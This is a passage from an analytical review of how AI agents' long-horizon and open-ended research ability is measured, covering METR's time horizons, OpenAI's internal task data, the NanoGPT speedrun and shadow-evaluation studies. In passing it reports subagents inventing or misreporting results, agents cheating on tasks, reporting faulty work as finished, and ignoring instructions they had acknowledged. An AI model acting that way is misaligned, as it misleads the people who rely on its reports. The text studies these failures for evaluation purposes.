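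These tasks bear most directly on one of the five parts of sustained agency, judging progress without quick feedback, and the results indicate a weakness there. They are much less informative about the other four, because an agent can write an evaluation design or score an argument without pursuing a goal for days, repairing an early mistake or giving up something now for a later gain. They complement TH2's long tasks, which can demand perseverance but tend to have a clear finish. A stronger test would combine the two, with several weeks of work and a result that only experts could assess.

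Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand the gap.

### Training favours work that a program can check

MIT Technology Review attributed the difference between coding and judgment to how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A program can run the tests on a piece of code in a minute, so in six months it could score about 260,000 attempts, one after another. Choosing a research direction might take six months to pay off, and even then people may disagree about whether it did.

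Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides some independent support in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found faster recent improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check automatically. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, another of Epoch's measures, even though a program can score its unusual machine-learning problems too. Epoch attributes this to models attempting the problems without external tools, a set-up that recent training has neglected. So progress may not speed up on a task just because a program can score it, and what companies choose to train on may matter as much. Epoch adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which are trained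 to work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

If training on checkable work drives the gains, agents should keep improving on tasks that take weeks, provided a program can score the result, but lag on judgment tasks that a person could do in an afternoon. This differs from what we would expect if long tasks were simply hard. The limited November results fit the training explanation, but nobody has measured both kinds of task on one scale, and expert ratings may be harsher than automatic tests for reasons unrelated to training.

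Automatically graded tests are biased in the same direction. The writer Ramez Naam makes this objection to AI benchmarks in general in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but he credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it in the November study.

In a heavily redacted study earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam points out that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to growth in spending and other inputs. Even if METR is right, AI could have sped up research by doing the checkable work while people decided what to try. The faster pace is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's models can choose a research direction.

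### Should METR keep measuring long tasks in human hours?

Some people would stop extending the time horizon beyond about 16 hours, mainly because work lasting more than a couple of days is rarely self-contained. An engineer with a two-week project asks colleagues questions, waits for decisions, and finds out halfway through that the customer wants something else. METR's method needs self-contained tasks, and two-week tasks of that kind are so unusual that doing well on them may predict little about ordinary two-week projects.

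METR has already run into this problem with MirrorCode, a collection it built with Epoch in which an agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing one. Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. The task is long, but the existing program fully specifies what the new one should do, and the agent can compare the two at any time. The collection differed from the rest of METR's suite and was already partly too easy for models before it was finished.

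A long task may be several shorter ones joined together. If a 16-hour task consists of two largely unrelated eight-hour tasks, an agent that solves it has shown that it is reliable over eight hours, and the extra length has tested its endurance but not its coherence. Few people can complete the hardest long tasks, so the human times come from the strongest few, and an hour in a 100-hour task may not be comparable to an hour in a short one.

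On the other hand, the human hour is the only unit that lets anyone compare a 2019 model with a 2026 model and interpret the difference. Other measures, such as how much faster researchers work with AI, may be more relevant to the dangers that concern METR. But with those alone, METR could learn that AI makes research ten times faster without knowing whether an agent's horizon was above 200 hours.

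Forecasters have tried to avoid the problem by converting other scores into hours. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number: among models that METR had measured, five more points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organization 80,000 Hours, did a similar conversion with Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. TH1.1 has no task that long. The conversion assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond METR's data, which a longer suite has to test.

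If METR keeps the horizon, Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing it with diagnostic plots that show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, especially as collections grow to include longer tasks. A second flat stretch, like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes, could appear among the new tasks. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder for models than 30-hour ones, perhaps because both consist of similar pieces, a model could go from a 30-hour horizon to a 100-hour horizon with little improvement, and the chart would show a sudden acceleration.

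To measure sustained agency, the plots would have to separate tasks by more than length. Two 100-hour tasks can place very different demands on an agent if one comes with a reference program to copy and the other requires finding out why customers are leaving. A single horizon averaged over both describes neither. Reporting results separately for tasks that can and can't be checked quickly would show whether agents improve on both. Human hours would remain a useful measure of length for the first kind, even if METR stopped using them for the second.

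## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The companies that build AI agents also use them all day for real work. Their researchers ask agents to write infrastructure code, watch training runs and explain unfamiliar code. These requests come with context and loose wording that METR's task suites mostly lack. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

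### How OpenAI measured its agents

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI became the first company to publish success rates on its own research tasks by task length and month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding-agent sessions from January to July in its research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The sample consists of whatever tasks these people gave the agents. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded when it could determine the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and excluded from the trend uncertain outcomes and any data point from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

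Success rates generally rose over those months, but in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks, a researcher had intervened at least once. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can, under human direction, do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, the interventions don't conflict with the announcement.

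METR's agents get no help, so it is fair to compare them only with agents that finish tasks alone. OpenAI's update of 18 November, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration*, reports that unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the September and November figures do not form one series.

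### Success depends on the kind of work

OpenAI also broke down unaided success by kind of work from 1 August to 18 October. The table combines OpenAI's main figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most of the other rows cover a single kind of task.

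| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. An agent writing it has to make design choices whose faults may appear only under heavy use. An agent monitoring a training run may work for much longer by the clock, but it repeats the same check each time, and the data from the run show the result. The 79% is therefore better evidence that agents can keep following a standing instruction than that they can pursue a loosely stated goal. The rates also pool tasks of different lengths, so length may explain some of the spread.

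Because success rates vary this much between kinds of task, the overall rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers at first delegate only serving work. If monitoring grows to 39% of what they delegate, overall success rises from 25% to 46%. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale at OpenAI, which saw notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, two of the things agents do best. Better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement, as The Rundown AI points out in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

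But OpenAI also found that researchers were increasingly handing over higher-level and longer tasks. If the requests within each length band also became harder, the published rates understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two effects.

High-level planning, the work that comes closest to setting a direction, made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced in the first eight months of the year. In interviews for the November report, researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. Researchers also complained that agents plan experiments poorly and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes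 that take a lot of human effort to correct. An agent that reports success on faulty work has misjudged its own progress, and over several weeks it would build on the mistake.

### The same tasks on METR's scale

OpenAI's two length bands are enough for a rough time horizon. On a logarithmic scale the middle of the 2–4 hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the 4–8 hour band is 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October the logits of the success rates were −0.16 (46%) and −0.62 (35%), so the logit falls by 0.46 per doubling. Then

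50% horizon: 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours

80% horizon: 1.39/0.46 = 3.0 doublings below 2.2 hours, or about 16 minutes

The same steps for March, set beside METR's horizons for OpenAI models of about the same time, give this table:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | 51 min | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | 13 min | 16 min |
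| METR's 50% horizon | 6.5 hours (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 11.3 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| METR's 80% horizon | 47 min (GPT-5.3-Codex) | – |
| Gap at 50% | 7.7-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Gap at 80% | 3.7-fold | – |

METR counted cheating as failure when it estimated 11.3 hours for Sol, and it doesn't consider the estimate robust. Sol dates from June, and OpenAI's researchers had probably moved on to stronger models by October, so the true gap that month was probably wider than fivefold.

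The 80% figures for OpenAI's tasks are extrapolated from much longer tasks, and small errors in the slope change them a lot. But the March results also show a large gap at lengths OpenAI measured directly. METR's curve for GPT-5.3-Codex predicts 63% success in the middle of the 2–4 hour band and 52% in the middle of the 4–8 hour band, while OpenAI's researchers saw 23% and 13%.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

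The gap looks far larger in Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart, much like OpenAI's, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Naam's OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The extrapolation above also gives 16 minutes, but without that adjustment, so the agreement is partly luck.

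Naam compares these figures with estimates from the rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on the models' scores, the rule gives 80% horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times the Google figure. He finds a discrepancy of more than 100-fold with the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress.

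He stresses that a fixed gap would matter little under exponential growth, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at METR's fastest estimate of the trend. He also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from its benchmark figure of 8.8 hours, which is a prediction for a test nobody had run, based on a relationship fitted to weaker models. METR's highest 80% horizon in Naam's account is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Against that figure, the gaps would be 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google. Four hours is a lower bound on what benchmarks imply, because the models released in the autumn were probably stronger.

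### Insiders work faster

The best candidate explanation for the rest is that the hours refer to different people's time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed skilled outsiders, and maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster in its small test. An OpenAI researcher is an insider, and Naam himself allows for a gap of up to tenfold.

If OpenAI's estimates describe how long tasks take its own staff, a tenfold correction would turn 16 minutes into 2.7 hours on METR's scale. It would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold and Google's to about fourfold, and would fully account for the March gaps of 7.7-fold at the 50% level and 3.7-fold at the 80% level. If the estimates describe how long tasks take a generic skilled person, as METR's do, the whole gap remains. OpenAI refers only to "human work", which fits either reading, and the choice between them matters more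 than any other correction.

Even in the favourable case, the correction explains the gap but doesn't make the agents more useful, because a lab deciding what to delegate cares how long the task would take its own staff.

### Vague and impossible requests

METR checks that its tasks are solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of tasks, however short they were. The 80% horizon would then depend more on the requests than on the agent.

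Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fifth of the requests in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible. Dividing the observed rates by 0.8 and repeating the calculation gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, no impossible requests | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 50% horizon, a fifth impossible | 72 min | 4.1 hours | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, no impossible requests | 13 min | 16 min | 18 months |
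| 80% horizon, a fifth impossible | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |

Assuming that a fifth of requests are impossible multiplies October's 80% horizon by 2.7. Naam's 16 minutes already includes a similar adjustment, so the assumption can't also reduce his 33-fold gap, but it does affect his claim about growth. If no requests are impossible, the 80% horizon barely changes in seven months, which agrees with Naam, but if a fifth are, it doubles about every six months, only a little slower than METR's trend. OpenAI's 50% horizon grows at close to METR's recent pace in both cases. The evidence that real-world progress is much slower than benchmark progress therefore comes mainly from the 80% level, where a few impossible requests lower the measured horizon most.

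Correcting for vague requests in the same way as impossible ones is too generous to the agents. A good colleague who gets an ambiguous instruction asks a question or makes a sensible guess, and sustained agency includes turning a loose request into a definite task. Failures caused by a researcher's imprecise request should therefore stay in the data, and only requests that nobody could have fulfilled should be removed.

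### Estimated lengths

Errors in the length estimates flatten the curve of success rate against task length, because some tasks listed at ten minutes really take an hour, and agents fail those more often. Of METR's estimates, 80% were accurate to within a factor of four. If OpenAI's are about as accurate, and the true lengths of its tasks typically vary by a factor of four around their average, the errors would make the slope nearly 40% too shallow. Correcting the slope while holding the 50% horizon fixed would raise the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.2.

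METR timed people on most of its tasks, so its own horizons have the same defect to a lesser degree, and not all of this factor counts towards the gap. But if OpenAI's estimates are consistently twice as long as the tasks really take, its agents' horizons are half as long as they seem and the gap doubles.

These corrections leave a wide range for how much of Naam's factor of 33 remains unexplained. With a tenfold insider advantage and a twofold effect from noisy lengths, less than a factor of two remains, which would mean that benchmarks predict real research work fairly well once the units match. If the estimates already use an outsider's pace, a factor of about 15 remains. That would mean something about real tasks, such as unclear goals or the need to work with other people's half-finished code, makes them much harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length. The spread from 79%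 to 25% by kind of work suggests that at least some of this extra difficulty is real, although task length may explain part of the spread too.

### Companies grading themselves

OpenAI chose the method, ran the classifier and published the results. Most of the errors likely to result would make its agents look better, which would widen the gap. A classifier that checks whether code runs could be as lenient as the automatic tests that passed patches the projects' maintainers would not have merged. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also make the agents look better. If the outcome was uncertain for a quarter of the tasks and all of those had failed, a reported success rate of 46% would really be about 35%.

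Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees' experience with a model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. In informal polls this autumn, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also gave those answers very little weight. A person who finishes one part of a project faster may only wait longer for the next part.

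A company can have reasons to overstate or understate its AI's abilities. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private data, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders can do calculations like Naam's with OpenAI's data, but Anthropic has published nothing comparable on success by task length. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

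Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The index behind this figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A broad prompt is probably closer to a loosely stated goal than most of OpenAI's requests are, but the figure measures a share of the work rather than a success rate, and supervisors may have made any number of corrections that it doesn't show.

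### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on the slope of a benchmark index before and after that date. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range, which also allows for non-statistical error, is 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its best guess is that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

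Much of the disagreement is about the trend line. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez describes Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump, and allowing for it leaves a speed-up of only about 1.4. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was 1.7 with public models alone and rose to 1.9 when METR included internal ones. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but came away convinced by it.

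The index is the main part of METR's case that outsiders can examine, because Anthropic redacted most of the rest, but it isn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The 80% attribution therefore rests largely on METR's judgment.

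METR limits its finding to "well specified tasks", and it warns that its index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Seven months at that rate adds 9.6 points, which should multiply the 80% horizon by 3.8 under the five-point rule. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 1.3 from March to October, or 2.3 if a fifth of the requests were impossible. Either way, it grew less than the index implied. The comparison is rough and covers OpenAI, not Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that a doubled pace on benchmarks means a doubled pace on loosely defined research.

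The index can also miss progress. METR notes that the growth of Anthropic's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have started solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

METR found that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance, with people still in charge. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions appear because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The researcher supplies the ideas and decides which results are worth pursuing, and each agent has to pursue its goal only for the length of one experiment. So a lab could double its pace with agents that never pursue a goal for longer than an afternoon. METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, but according to McCandlish's summary, it concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model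 training on its own.

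## Open-ended research: the NanoGPT speedrun and two unpublished research questions

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose most of the ideas that agents test. In two experiments published in the summer of 2026, agents chose the ideas themselves. METR asked agents to make a small language model train faster and timed the result. A team led by researchers at Princeton University gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged what the agents produced.

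### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares what a person and an agent achieve with the same money. It plots improvement against dollars spent, with one curve for human work and one for the agent. The agent's curve usually climbs quickly and then flattens, because the agent finds the easy improvements cheaply and then finds few others. The human curve climbs more slowly but keeps rising. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross, beyond which a person achieves more than the agent for the same money.

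If a person gains 1% for every c dollars, and A(x) is the agent's gain in percent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the budget x at which

A(x) = x/c

In METR's test, c was $2,500 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, so for $3,300 it gained about 1.3%, as a person would have. For $10,000, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, while a person would have gained 4%.

An agent that beats a person at small budgets can still lose at large ones, even if it is run many times. METR explains this with an analogy to apple picking. Agents can reach only the low apples, so a second run looks for apples that the first run has already picked. More spending helps only if the agent comes up with new kinds of ideas. If agents one day keep pace with people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the horizon will be undefined.

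### Six agents on the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Contestants may change the model's design, the training schedule or the code. They set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated the cost of this progress by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took them 142 hours and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than what the contributors remembered. METR arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost is probably higher, because this estimate excludes some 500 further hours that one contributor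 spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas.

The six agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each had one run of up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 GPUs. METR's harness prompted them to keep going because agents often declare themselves finished before trying very hard.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero, because the progress in their logs vanished when METR timed their final versions again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which is worth one or two typical human contributions. These dollar figures depend heavily on the guess about human cost:

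| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speed-ups don't depend on that guess, so they are the firmer result. But they come from a single run per model, and a second run might have ranked the models differently.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. The accepted ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the model, a bottleneck the agent had found itself by timing each training step. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the training schedule and giving the last stage a larger share of it. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling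 with knobs" and rejected changes that worked only for this contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model once it was very close to that target.

The agents set their own subgoals, but most were of one kind. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One studied the model's behaviour for about 20 hours before forming the hypothesis behind a 0.7% gain. The other tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked gave a 3.1% gain. Both pursued ideas that would probably fail for the chance of a larger gain. This is a modest form of planning ahead, and the agents did little of it.

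The goal was open-ended, since nobody told the agents what to change, but they had a clear measure of progress and could time any version as often as they liked. The timings were noisy, though, so judging progress took some care. If an agent tries 50 changes that do nothing, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of the 50 will look about 0.7% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seem to have mistaken noise for improvement in this way, although METR had told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs each.

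### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no clean score. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test because conference decisions are quite inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

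Both papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits, and controlled, by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from a table of labelled examples without further training. The agent had to design an alarm for when new data make the model less accurate, and explain why the alarm suits TabPFN in particular.

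Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and open access to the web. The researchers stepped in three times, to patch a bug in the OpenClaw harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, obtained outside reviews through websites and email, and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of eleven colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

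The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the choice of traits, measures and training data hard to justify. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers found the writing nearly impossible to follow, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

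### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' first subgoals were good, and both reviewers thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned ideas at the first setback. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-made or synthetic data, took a weak result as a refutation and moved to something less interesting. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, once one method had given some basic positive results. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.

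The agents handled smaller repairs much better. Subagents (helpers started by the main agent) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. When a repeat experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. In the personality run, the agent tested a rival method under equal conditions and gave up its own main claim when the rival performed equally well. The agents could recover from errors within an approach, but neither abandoned a failing approach and started again.

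Lack of feedback was not the main obstacle, since the agents had a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. Its complaints overlapped with the human ones, including the objection that the traits were "hand-picked". But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the one outside tool that reviewed their early drafts favorably. Wang and colleagues similarly found that agents in the failed multi-agent runs they studied usually had evidence against an error and didn't act on it.

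It's unclear how good the AI reviewer was. It rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. It was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" where the human experts saw no case for acceptance.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about exploration time and then ignored them, and only one of the two used its paid credit for the strongest review tool. Both finished with more than half of their usage budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. METR's harness had pushed its agents to continue, whereas these agents had no such push and stopped before reaching their goal.

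Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, which restarted the agent if it stopped early. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate on a larger scale or to write the paper. It found real data to test its alarm on, a clear improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Both agents managed their multi-day budgets poorly, Opus 4.8 by spending too little and Sol by spending too fast.

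### How far two small studies reach

Two rejections are weak evidence about whether openness made these tasks hard, because the tasks' length alone could explain them. Suppose each question takes a researcher three months, or about 500 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, whose log-odds of success fall by 0.4 each time the human time doubles, would succeed at a 500-hour task about 10% of the time, if METR's curve held for tasks that long. It would fail two such tasks in a row about 80% of the time, even if a program could check the result. The logs are better evidence, because they show agents giving up on ideas with days left.

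No one gave a skilled person the same six days and budget, either. The original researchers had months and far more computing power. A human paper written in a week might also have failed, though probably in a different way.

The harness may have contributed to the forgotten instructions. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, each erasing context the agent had built up. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the two runs were about equally poor, but both runs had resets. The Codex run is stronger evidence for their view.

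The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark that also takes research directions from paper authors, notes that the graders assessed the attempts only after seeing them. One core team member also co-authored the TabPFN paper, and the team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. On the other hand, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea for the method came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. The team also published the reviews and most of the logs.

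METR's study has an objective score, but it covers only one problem, on a model far smaller than those that AI companies sell. The starting code contained at least one improvement made by AI, so some of the easier improvements may already have been found. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR tested neither people working with AI nor the newest models of the time.

### Newer models

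Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with a model released since August. The closest work is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight new AI research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed agent writes the code. At least two human experts tackled each problem under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one GPU. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

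This is a large advance on models of a year earlier, but efficiency is improving much faster than quality. The compute a model needs to match an expert has been halving every three months since December 2025. The quality of its final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of the problems, which brings the test closer to the conditions Kirgis and colleagues set. Claude Opus 5's advantage over the expert fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion. The drop is not statistically significant with four problems, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 usually took its tests from its training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5 often looked for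 public data that resembled what it expected to face, which is a more sensible way to judge progress without feedback.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent much.

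*Infrathon* (2026), a separate benchmark, tests whether one long run achieves more than several short ones. Agents optimized AI software under a fixed GPU budget. They spent it either on one long run or on two or four shorter runs, with only the best short run counted. If agents merely sampled ideas at random, the long run should have had no advantage, but it won nine of twelve comparisons. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. So at least one current model builds on its earlier work over many hours when the problem has a clear score.

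The benefit of more effort is less clear when people judge the result. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model, which people then rated. Agents that used more GPU time did not produce better-rated models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two whose agents had used about 1,000. But the ten agents were all different, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of effort from differences in ability.

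*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that also chose its own research questions, and it finished a paper each time. AI reviewers rated the papers as borderline or better for a workshop, below main-conference standard, and low in novelty, but nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. People still supplied part of the direction, because during development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced.

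## Agents left to run: simulated businesses, goal drift and incoherence

The research agents usually stopped before their time ran out, so their runs show little about whether an agent would keep to one goal for weeks. A simulation can test this because it can cover months in a few hours, and the software can prompt the agent to continue whenever it stops. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Both are founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

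The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email, waits a few days for delivery, and tells a helper agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, product range, weather and day of the week. Each of these jobs is easy, so a poor result suggests that the agent couldn't keep doing them.

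A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the token count overstates its length. The average is about 12,500 tokens per message, and most of these are probably recent history that the model processes again at every step. The model's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to rely on notes for anything older.

The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

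| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
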